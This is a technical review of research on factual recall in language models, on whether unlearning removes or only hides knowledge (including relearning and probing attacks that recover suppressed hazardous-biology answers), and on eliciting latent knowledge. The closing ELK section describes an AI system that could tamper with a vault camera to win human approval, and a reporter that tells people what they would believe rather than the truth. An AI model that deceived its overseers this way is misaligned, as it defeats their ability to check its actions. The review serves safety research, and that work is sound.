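The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect combinations directly. A neuron would become active only if the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan, and would then add everything the model knows about Michael Jordan. Google DeepMind tested this in three ways, and it failed each time. Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers damaged performance, so the layers build on one another instead of working side by side. Different facts about Jordan also depended on different neurons. The team found nine facts that the model knew about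 him and disabled the neurons one at a time, and the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The last test measured how strongly a neuron responds to a combination beyond its responses to the separate names:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael other}) - E(\text{other Jordan}) + E(\text{other other})$$

Here $E$ is average activity and "other" stands for a different name. The result is zero for a neuron that only adds up its inputs, and positive for one that detects the pair. In the neurons that fed the extracting head, typically only about 23% of this excess arose in the neuron itself, and earlier layers had computed the rest.

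The team's second hypothesis was that the first few MLP layers scramble the names, giving each full name a vector unrelated to any other, and that later layers look up the scrambled versions. If so, no probe should be able to read the sport during the scrambling. But probes read it better with each layer, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not cause. The MLP layers did break up much of the additive structure, as the hypothesis predicts. The team suspects that a weaker version is partly true, but found it very hard to test.

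One neuron did have a recognisable role. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and disabling it made the model worse at predicting baseball. But it also responded to the word "External" in "External links" on Wikipedia pages. Calling it the baseball neuron would therefore be accurate for predictions about these athletes but misleading about what it does elsewhere.

The team says it mostly failed, after six or seven months of full-time work. It advises other researchers to treat the early layers as a lookup table that takes in names and outputs attributes, and to study how later layers use those attributes. It acknowledges that 1,500 facts are few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers, so many explanations could fit the same data. The team sees the failure as evidence that this approach will never explain a whole model, though researchers disagree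 about how much safety work needs such an explanation.

### Why memorised facts may have no further structure

Google DeepMind gives a reason why the failure may not be due to poor tools. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for does not help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for, so a model has to learn each case separately. In recognising handwritten digits, by contrast, edges and loops help with every new example, so a researcher who looks inside a digit classifier can hope to find neurons that detect edges. If a task is pure memorisation, by definition no general feature of the input helps to solve it. The intermediate steps can then represent only arbitrary mixtures of individual cases, such as "three parts LeBron James, one part Aaron Judge". A complete description of such a network would be the list of all its inputs and outputs.

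This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it depends on how close real facts come to pure memorisation. Athletes' sports are only fairly close. A probe can predict the sport better than chance from the last token of the name alone, and the name's origin may be a further clue. Many other facts follow rules with exceptions, like English plurals, and facts about the same subject often go together, as playing in the NBA goes with playing basketball. Where such regularities exist, the argument allows for meaningful intermediate steps. It also leaves open that the lookup is organised in some other way, for instance that each neuron is a weak predictor and the layers add up the predictions. The team struggled to rule out such ideas because whenever it eliminated one version, several similar ones remained.

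Even if the argument is correct, it limits researchers' ability to explain how a model recalls facts more than their ability to read those facts. The linear reader recovered the sports of most athletes without a theory of how the MLPs found them. But it needed each athlete's name, and nobody has shown how to list a table's entries by inspecting the weights. Trying every possible name is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion names of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. Treating the lookup as a table is therefore a smaller loss for someone with a list of facts to check than for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

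### Where a fact seems to lie and where editing works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the best place to change a fact is where causal tracing locates it, as it should be if tracing shows where the model stores the fact. They found, as Geva and colleagues report, that editing weights outside the places suggested by localisation methods can also change a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, add that editing often worked best in places that localisation had not picked out.

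Causal tracing restores a hidden state, so it shows where information is present while the model processes one sentence. The weights that supplied the information may be in earlier layers. An edit only has to change the answer. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a researcher could overwrite whatever links the tower to Paris, or could add a stronger link to Rome in a later layer. Both edits would produce the same answer, but the second would leave the old link in the weights. Hochman and colleagues similarly suggest that recall needs several successive transformations of the name's hidden state, and that an edit can succeed by interfering with any necessary one.

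Because of this mismatch, a developer trying to make a model unlearn a fact cannot assume that the layers a tracing method picks out are the right ones to change. A change in the model's answer after an edit also does not show that the edit reached the place where the model stored the original fact.

### More than one path to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers a model needs to recall a given fact. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each prompt had a one-token answer that the model got right. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

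The researchers first look for the earliest layer at which the model can stop processing the name and still answer "German". To test a layer, they freeze the name's hidden state by copying it from that layer into all later ones. On average, the earliest such layer was between layers 4 and 5 of Llama's 32 and around layer 8 of Qwen's 36, which fits the older finding that enrichment finishes early.

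They then test which of the layers up to that point they can skip, using a second run on a prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", where the answer is "English". They feed Merkel's initial vectors directly into a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with hidden states from the Gates run, so that the skipped layers cannot contribute anything about Merkel. In the paper's example, jumping to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". They repeat the test from layer 4, each time jumping as far as they can while preserving "German", until the name needs no more processing. The layers they land on form a path.

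The paths had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vectors as one step, so no single layer retrieved the fact. The title's claim that recall is non-contiguous, meaning that it skips layers, holds much better for Qwen than for Llama. In Qwen, 79% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% in Llama.

To look for other paths, the researchers ran the search again and let it end anywhere in the model. They found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, they could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

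This is good evidence that no single sequence of layers is necessary, but weaker evidence that the model stores the fact twice. The researchers count a path as an alternative if it differs at all from the first, so the two may share layers, and perhaps the weights that matter most. They also intervened only at the tokens of the name, so neither path would include knowledge that enters later in the sentence.

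Hochman and colleagues state two limits. Their search always takes the longest jump available and never goes back to try a shorter one, so it can miss paths, and they regard their figures as a lower bound on redundancy. They also do not know whether a model uses the deeper paths when nobody interferes with it, or whether these are leftovers from training. In one check, they filled the skipped layers with something more neutral than Bill Gates's hidden states. The lengths of the paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended about three to four layers deeper, so part of what the search finds depends on how the researchers disturb the model.

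A path that the model never uses would matter little to an account of ordinary recall. It matters more to a developer who wants to show that a fact is gone, because unlearning that damages only the usual path might leave another one working. This is still uncertain, because the experiment opened the alternative paths by copying hidden states by hand and did not test whether a prompt or further training can also open them.

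### Which facts researchers have sampled

Most of these results come from very similar prompts. Three of the five studies in the table took theirs from CounterFact, a collection of short factual sentences that Meng and colleagues built.

| Study | Models | Facts | Prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) | About 1,200 per model, from CounterFact | Those the model completed correctly |
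| Google DeepMind | Pythia 2.8B | Sports of about 1,500 athletes | Those with over 50% probability on the correct sport |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Mainly Pythia 2.8B | A small hand-written set | Those with the correct answer among the ten most likely tokens |
| Choe and colleagues | 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters | 100 per model, from CounterFact | Those the model completed correctly |
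| Hochman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | 2,000 per model, from CounterFact | Those with a one-token answer that the model gave correctly |

The last column matters most for safety. Every study kept only prompts on which the model gave the right answer or at least ranked it near the top. That makes sense for tracing how a model produces an answer, but it means that the studies almost exclusively describe expressed knowledge. They provide no direct evidence about facts that a model stores but doesn't give, and verifying unlearning and detecting withheld knowledge depend on those facts.

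The answers are also short. Measures such as the indirect effect track the probability of one token, so researchers choose facts whose answer is a single word, or study only the answer's first token. The subject is nearly always a named entity, so they know where to add noise and which token to watch.

Limited evidence suggests that other kinds of recall work differently. *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2* compares facts about a subject with passages that GPT-2 repeats word for word. In both cases, attention carried information from earlier tokens to the last one, but this tended to happen around layers 10 to 15 for the repeated passages and around layer 30 for the facts. The Google DeepMind team expects its account to hold for recalling attributes of a named entity, but not necessarily for recall that takes several steps of reasoning.

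A procedure, such as how to bleed the brakes on a bicycle, has several steps in a fixed order. A model can express it in many wordings, and no single next word shows whether the model has learned it. Tracing the first word of the third step would mostly explain how the model continues a list. Tacit skill is even further from the cases studied. A model that can recognise a badly organised paragraph, or code that will be hard to maintain, may not store any sentence that says how, and the skill has no subject for a researcher to corrupt or attribute to restore.

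Some knowledge is also spread over many texts. A model might learn from thousands of articles that a certain newspaper favours one political party, although none of them says so. The newspaper has a name, so the three stages might apply, with early layers adding the political leaning as one more attribute. The model might instead work out the leaning each time from many separate associations. None of the five studies tested which happens.

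## How can we tell whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it?

A developer who wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 can train it until it stops giving the year. The training may have removed the year from the weights, or only suppressed it, leaving it there but harder to reach. Circuit studies do little to distinguish the two because they mostly trace facts that a model still gives. Researchers have instead tried to recover the missing facts and to work out what success or failure shows.

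### What the main methods change

Most unlearning methods consist of further training with a new objective. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable. Gradient ascent does the opposite for texts in the forget set, and it soon ruins the model if nothing holds it back. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on a retain set, a collection of texts whose content the model should keep. The training minimises

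$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

where each term on the right measures how badly the model predicts those texts, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts.

Gradient ascent is hard to control because a probability can always fall further, so large updates continue long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the updates as they succeed. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, give a loss that for a single question $x$ and answer $y$ amounts to

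$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \log r), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in a frozen copy of the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. At the start, $r = 1$ and the push against the answer is as strong as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the push falls to 18% of its initial strength when the answer is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and to 2% when it is a hundredth as probable. SimNPO, a simplified version, doesn't use the frozen copy.

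Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's hidden states instead of targeting its answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) describes how RMU trains the model to produce a fixed random vector at a chosen layer when the text is on an unwanted topic, so that later layers receive only noise. The training also keeps the hidden states for other texts unchanged.

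Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by their aim. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU and training on wrong answers as attempts to suppress it. But a method's aim does not determine its result, because none of these objectives refers to where the model stores a fact. Training can satisfy them through any change that keeps the model from giving the answer.

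Question scores can't show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, the model Llama-3-8B correctly answered 69% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology before unlearning. It scored 25% after unlearning with RMU and 26% after unlearning with SimNPO, about what guessing gives with four options. The researchers then tried several ways of prompting the models to draw out the answers. With the most successful one, the RMU model scored only 28%, but the SimNPO model scored 60%.

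Resistance to prompts is poor evidence that RMU removed the knowledge. The same RMU model correctly answered only 26 of 100 safe questions on neighbouring topics, all of which the original model had answered correctly. Doshi and Stickland also give a reason to doubt that RMU removes much. In their experiments, it cut a closely related Llama model's score on hazardous biology from 71% to 11%, which is below the guessing rate because the model often gave no usable answer. They then trained the model on ordinary web pages, and it scored 72%. They used 1,000 training steps, though 100 were enough in most of their experiments on general biology. Such brief training on unselected web pages could hardly have taught the model a specialised subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The two studies ran RMU with different settings, and the second result does not prove that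 the first model kept its knowledge.

### Removal as zero information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without reference to any place in the model. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and imagine training the model again in a world where the answer was 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights it leaves behind should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. With $\theta$ for the trained weights, $U$ for the unlearning process and $Y$ for the correct answer, the condition is

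$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the answer amounts to one bit. An attacker who studies the weights and then picks the right year with probability $p$ has shown that they hold at least

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits about it. That comes to 0.19 bits for an attacker who is right 75% of the time and 0.53 bits for one who is right 90% of the time.

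The definition is stricter than a question score. A model fails it if it retains the fact that the organisation's 75th anniversary was in 2023, because in the other world the anniversary would have fallen in 2024. A model can also fail by making the correct answer too unlikely. If gradient ascent has driven the probability of 1948 almost to zero and left that of 1949 unchanged, an attacker can pick the year with the unusually low probability. But a model with all its weights set to zero meets the condition, so developers have to measure usefulness separately. Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge, since basic intuition about history already rules out a founding date a million years ago.

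Nobody can check the condition directly, because it would require training many models in both worlds and comparing their weights. The researchers therefore devised an approximate test.

### Training on some facts to recover others

The test splits the forget set at random into a part $T$ for training and a part $V$ for evaluation. An attacker trains the unlearned model on the facts in $T$, then asks it about those in $V$. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing everything in $T$ would not help anyone work out an answer in $V$. If the model now answers questions from $V$, it must have had those facts all along. The reason to expect this is that the developer unlearned both parts together. If the model only acquired a general tendency to hold back such facts, undoing that tendency for $T$ should undo it for $V$ as well. A developer then looks for the unlearning method that does best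 against the strongest attack:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\right)\right]$$

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts. The first set was major events of the 20th century and their years. The second came from MMLU, a general knowledge test, whose questions they regrouped into broad categories with little overlap. The third came from WMDP, a benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and they chose questions so that few relied on the same information. The fourth was the random birth years of invented people, which they first taught to the model. For each set, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a model could not pass just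 by avoiding one format.

They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, and they kept unlearning mild enough that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%. Their measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

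For the three sets the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning made little difference. On the historical dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU had damaged the model enough to reduce its retain accuracy to 25%.

The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on questions with four options. An 88% recovery rate then means a score of 61.6%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting 25 percentage points from both scores lowers the recovery rate from 88% to 81%, which still supports the conclusion that most of the information had stayed in the weights.

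For the invented birthdays, recovery was still high after RMU but fell below 35% after gradient difference and wrong answers. As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy was at most 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is hardly distinguishable from the control's result. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short extra round of training change the model only superficially and are easy to remove. Benchmarks that use such facts may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it would be for hazardous knowledge that a model learned in its main training.

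Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test can find facts that are known to be there. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Because the first half could not change, it still held the hidden birthdays. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%, so the test found nearly all the hidden knowledge in this case. Deeb and Roger expect the test could fail if a model hid each fact in a different place, because uncovering one fact would not uncover the others.

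Requiring independence also limits what the test can cover. A developer can't split the ability to program into two unrelated parts. Even ordinary facts support one another, and some researchers take that as a reason to unlearn more of them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looks for chains of other facts from which a model could infer each target, and compares unlearning the targets alone with unlearning the supporting facts too. If a model can infer facts in $V$ from those in $T$, retraining on $T$ will raise the score even if no hidden knowledge survived.

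### What later methods achieve

Newer methods often make relearning slower or less complete, but the knowledge may still be there. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five established methods to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters until it answered no questions about the targeted facts correctly. Retraining on a small share of the facts then raised accuracy above 60% in the worst case. Training on 1,000 general instruction examples unrelated to the targeted facts also restored some of those facts in most of the resulting models.

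Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) report much better resistance in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*. Their method inserts an extra step after some MLP layers that deletes certain directions from the hidden state:

$$P = I - Q^{\top} Q$$

The rows of $Q$ are directions that matter for the unwanted topic but hardly matter for the retain set. Once the projection deletes a component of the hidden state, later layers cannot rebuild it from what remains. The researchers unlearned one category of school biology questions in a 7-billion-parameter model, then retrained it for five epochs on neighbouring categories. After this retraining, its accuracy on the unlearned category was 38.3%, compared with at least 50.6% for every other method they tested.

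The method trains only the projections, about 100,000 parameters, and appears to leave the original weights unchanged. If so, an attacker with access to the weights could remove the projections and recover the original model. The method would then be suppression by Deeb and Roger's definition, however well it withstands retraining.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning the goal of unlearning. In its analysis, the upper limit on the delay depends on both how badly the model predicts the forgotten texts and how difficult the training problem is for the algorithm solving it. The delay is hard to interpret because a method could make the training problem more difficult without changing the stored information. Deeb and Roger tested one model built to resist retraining, and by trying more learning rates and longer training, they recovered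 as much information from it as from the original model.

### Information that the output does not show

A model's hidden states can contain an answer that has no effect on its output. A small example shows how. Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the model turns them into scores for two possible answers:

$$s_{1948} = h_1 + h_2, \qquad s_{1949} = -h_1 + h_2$$

The probability of 1948 is then $1/(1+e^{-2h_1})$, which depends only on $h_1$ because $h_2$ changes both scores equally. A model with $h_1 = 2$ gives 1948 a probability of 98%. Suppose that unlearning sets $h_1$ to 0 but leaves $h_2$ at 3 when the stored year is 1948 and at −3 when it is 1949. The model now gives each year a probability of 50% in both cases, but anyone who reads $h_2$ can still tell which year is stored.

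Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general theorem of this kind. They consider a direction $v$ in the last hidden state $R$, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how much a step along $v$ can change the scores of different words relative to one another. $S$ is the sensitive answer, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the word the model produces. $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given answer, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around that average, and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely the averages spread. Then

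$$I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The first bound concerns what the hidden state contains and does not involve $\varepsilon$. Even if $\varepsilon = 0$, so that the output reveals nothing, the hidden state contains as much as before.

The theorem requires the noise to be Gaussian and independent of both the text and the answer. A transformer does not meet this requirement, because it computes its hidden state from the text without any randomness, so there is no noise once the text and the answer are fixed. The first bound also gives no information when there are only finitely many possible answers, because $N(\mu_S)$ is then zero. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model in which meanings vary continuously. The two-number example supports the theorem's main point without these assumptions,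 but neither the theorem nor the example shows that actual unlearning methods hide knowledge in this way.

Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore looked for leftover knowledge in each layer of unlearned models. For each layer, they trained a probe, a new copy of the model's output step, to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. Each probe writes out an answer, unlike a linear probe that picks one of four options.

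The experiments used three benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about invented authors, which a model learns in an extra round of training, and the forget set here was 400 questions about 20 of those authors. MUSE-News contains news passages and questions about news events, also taught in extra training. The third benchmark was the biology questions from WMDP, with the answer options removed. On all three, the probes generally recovered more knowledge from the hidden states than the models gave in their output. For example, one MUSE-News question asks in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. RMU had done well against linear probes in earlier work, but these probes found more leftover knowledge in models unlearned with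 RMU than in those unlearned with NPO and SimNPO.

### What a probe needs for comparison

Such a probe may be reading knowledge from the hidden states or learning it from its own training questions. Each probe for the Llama model used on MUSE-News has about 131 million adjustable weights (32,000 vocabulary tokens times 4,096 numbers per hidden state), which gives it ample capacity to learn. Training can help the probe even on test questions it has not seen, by teaching it what a typical answer looks like. It may also learn about the subject of a test question from other questions. TOFU has 20 questions for each author, so if the split was random, nearly every author in the test questions also appeared in the training questions. Comparing the probe with the model's ordinary output does not separate the two explanations, because only the probe was trained to answer forget-set questions after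 unlearning.

The control that would settle this is the same probe, with the same training, on a model that never had the knowledge. For TOFU this would be cheap, since the authors are fictitious and the Llama model had not met them before the extra training. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report such a control. With one, a tester could estimate how much of the original knowledge is left:

$$\text{share left} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}$$

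where each $A$ is the probe's accuracy on a model. Suppose the probe gets 40% right on the unlearned model, 30% on the model that never had the facts and 70% on the original. Only a quarter of the knowledge would then be left, although the 40% on its own looks alarming. The MUSE-News example about the stag party is some evidence of real leftovers, because a probe is unlikely to hit the right year by chance. But a few examples can't show how often the probes read an answer and how often they guessed it.

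### Training against the probe

The researchers' own method, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), uses the probes during unlearning. It finds the best probes for the current model at four layers, then changes the model so that those probes do worse:

$$\min_\theta \left[ L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\, \mathcal{L}_p(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) \right]$$

$L_f$ is the NPO loss, $L_r$ is the retain loss, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the error of the best probes $\phi^*$ over the chosen layers $L_p$. The extra work added about two hours to a training run that otherwise took one or two hours.

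The table gives some of the results on MUSE-News. Verbatim scores measure how closely a model continues the original articles, and knowledge scores measure how well it answers questions about them. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. Relearning was 75 training steps on a small part of the forget set.

| Model | Verbatim | Verbatim after relearning | Knowledge | Knowledge after relearning | Leakage over 64 sampled answers |
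|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | not tested | 63.7 | not tested | 96.4 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 90.9 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 92.0 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 80.6 |

PARS performs best after relearning and when the testers draw 64 answers per question, but a leakage score of 80.6 is far from what removal would produce. On TOFU it scored 13.0 on the forget questions, about half the original model's 26.7. The paper's summary is more favourable than its tables. It calls the TOFU result perfect forgetting and claims that PARS lowers the relearning scores by 61% and 19% compared with SAM, but the figures above give reductions of about 35% and 10%.

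After relearning, the SimNPO model scored 78.9 on verbatim recall, well above the original model's 56.3. It can't have recovered more than the original model knew, so at least part of its score comes from what it learned during the test. The same must be true to some degree of the other scores in that column, including the one for PARS. Separating recovered knowledge from new learning would require putting a model that never saw the articles through the same 75 steps.

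The researchers also tested PARS on an easier task than removing hazardous knowledge. They did not apply it to WMDP, and both benchmarks they used consist of facts added in extra training, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove. PARS trains against one kind of probe at four layers, so a different method might still find knowledge that these probes no longer detect.

### How tests find knowledge that was never there

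A strong test is likely to find whatever knowledge a model has stored, but it can also give the model knowledge it never had. *BLUR* (2025) trained unlearned models on texts at varying distances from the forgotten subject. Every kind of text raised the scores, and closely related texts raised them most. Related texts may be better at bringing back stored knowledge, or they may contain more of the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* proposes that evaluators give the model as little new information as possible, in prompts or in training. Training on unrelated web pages, as Doshi and Stickland did, fits this proposal well, but it may miss knowledge that only training on more closely related text would bring out.

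Flaws in the questions can have the same effect. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model sees one candidate answer at a time, so it cannot compare them. When they trained models on deliberately false biology texts, scores often rose. The team suspects the texts made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions, since false texts could not have taught them the right answers.

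Even a model retrained without the unwanted data may not be a clean control. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) studied classifiers that had to forget a whole class. Some methods reduced accuracy on that class to 0%, and the researchers could restore it completely from the hidden states. But they could also restore much of it in a control model retrained without that class. They attribute this to general features the control kept from earlier pretraining. A test that also recovers the class from the control cannot distinguish an unlearned model from one retrained without the data.

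*Position* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge an unlearned model by how closely it matches a named reference model that approximates training without the forget set. The unlearned model should keep every ability the reference has and no others. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) made such comparisons with independently retrained models. Methods that looked successful from the model's output left traces in the hidden states that were larger than the normal variation between retrained models. When trained on the forgotten information, the unlearned models also recovered it faster than the retrained models learned it.

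### Models that never learned the facts

For hazardous knowledge, the best available reference is a model trained without it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list typical of the unwanted biology, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. Another filter sent flagged documents to a classifier for a second check and used less than 1% of the total training compute. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the unwanted topic, they scored close to chance when they could not see all the answer options together.

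The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning the topic. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. General training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles hidden states on unwanted topics much as RMU does, because the suppressed knowledge was still in the model. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores on the topic at all, because they would have had to learn the subject.

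Testers can use filtered models as a baseline for relearning speed. If an unlearned model relearns a topic much faster than a filtered model of the same kind, it probably retained something that helped it relearn. One attack, which altered hidden states directly, did work on the filtered models, but only on multiple-choice questions with all options visible. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models to pick out likely options and did not give them the knowledge.

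They also gave the models a passage containing the answer along with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology, so a correct answer in this test doesn't show what the weights contain. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the answer in the prompt. Missing knowledge wouldn't explain that failure, so it is a sign of suppression, though it doesn't show whether the facts are still in the weights. No model, whatever its safeguards, withstood retraining on the topic combined with a passage in the prompt.

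Filtering is an imperfect reference because a filter can miss documents, and nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens to check. The models were also small by current standards, and their training stopped once the unfiltered version scored above 50% on the WMDP biology questions. The researchers say 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think collecting suitable training text may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

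### What the tests certify without a theory of storage

A tester doesn't need to know where knowledge is stored in a model to prove that it remained after unlearning. If a test recovers the forgotten facts from the unlearned model but fails on a reference model that never had them, the unlearned model must have kept the information in some form. Deeb and Roger showed this for gradient difference and RMU, provided that the facts they used are as independent of one another as they intended. The strongest claims about leftover knowledge in hidden states still lack the test on a reference model.

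When no test recovers the knowledge, the result covers only the attacks that the tester tried. For example, a developer could truthfully state that a model still scored like the filtered reference after 10,000 steps of training on a given collection of texts. This helps anyone deciding whether to release the weights, because it indicates how much training an attacker would need. It does not establish zero mutual information, which would require the strongest possible attack to fail. As with sampling a forget set, one unforeseen way of hiding knowledge could make the test miss all of it. Knowledge might survive, for instance, in the redundant recall paths found in circuit studies. Even if developers target the unlearning at components that a circuit study identified, they would still need to run these tests afterwards.

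Filtering can support a stronger claim, because it does not depend on examining the weights. If $D$ is the training data and $\theta$ the weights that result from it, then

$$I(\theta; Y) \le I(D; Y)$$

A model's weights cannot hold more information about a fact than its training data did, so if filtering removes every trace of the fact from the data, the weights won't contain it either, regardless of the architecture or how the model stores facts. The difficulty is showing that the filter caught every statement of the fact and everything that implies it, such as a dated anniversary that reveals a founding year. An unlearned model has no such guarantee, because its training data did contain the fact, and many methods use the fact again during unlearning. To show from the weights alone that the fact is gone, researchers would have to know every form in which the model could have stored it.

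## Can a model's internal states answer questions that people cannot check?

Some researchers test unlearning by searching a model's hidden states for knowledge that a developer wanted to remove. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) search these states for answers that people want but cannot check.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond and is filmed by a camera. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video would look good to a person. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted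 video would still show a diamond on its stand, so people would approve the plan.

The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, such as when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would have to hope that the reporter also answers honestly in cases they do not understand.

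Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusion about the diamond into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. They agree whenever people can see what happened, but if a fake diamond looks perfect on camera, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

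Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get every one right. Both reporters then match all 1,000 labels, so the training data provide no reason to prefer either. If people get ten videos wrong and the predictor does not, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990, so the mistakes push training towards the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

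Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and look for a counterexample to each. The person operating the vault could label her own attempts at tampering, which an observer might miss. But a reporter could learn to simulate an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still miss tricks that depend on facts nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but bringing people to the predictor's level of understanding might take far more computation than the predictor's ordinary training. Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human belief. This fails if the predictor's model of the world is so large and unfamiliar that translating it is more complicated than simulating a person.

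The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describes contest entries, includes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. Suppose the camera shows the same thing in two cases, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, because it depends only on what a person would see, while a direct translator can answer differently. But sensitivity is easier to achieve than honesty, since a reporter whose answers varied with some irrelevant detail of the theft would also be sensitive.

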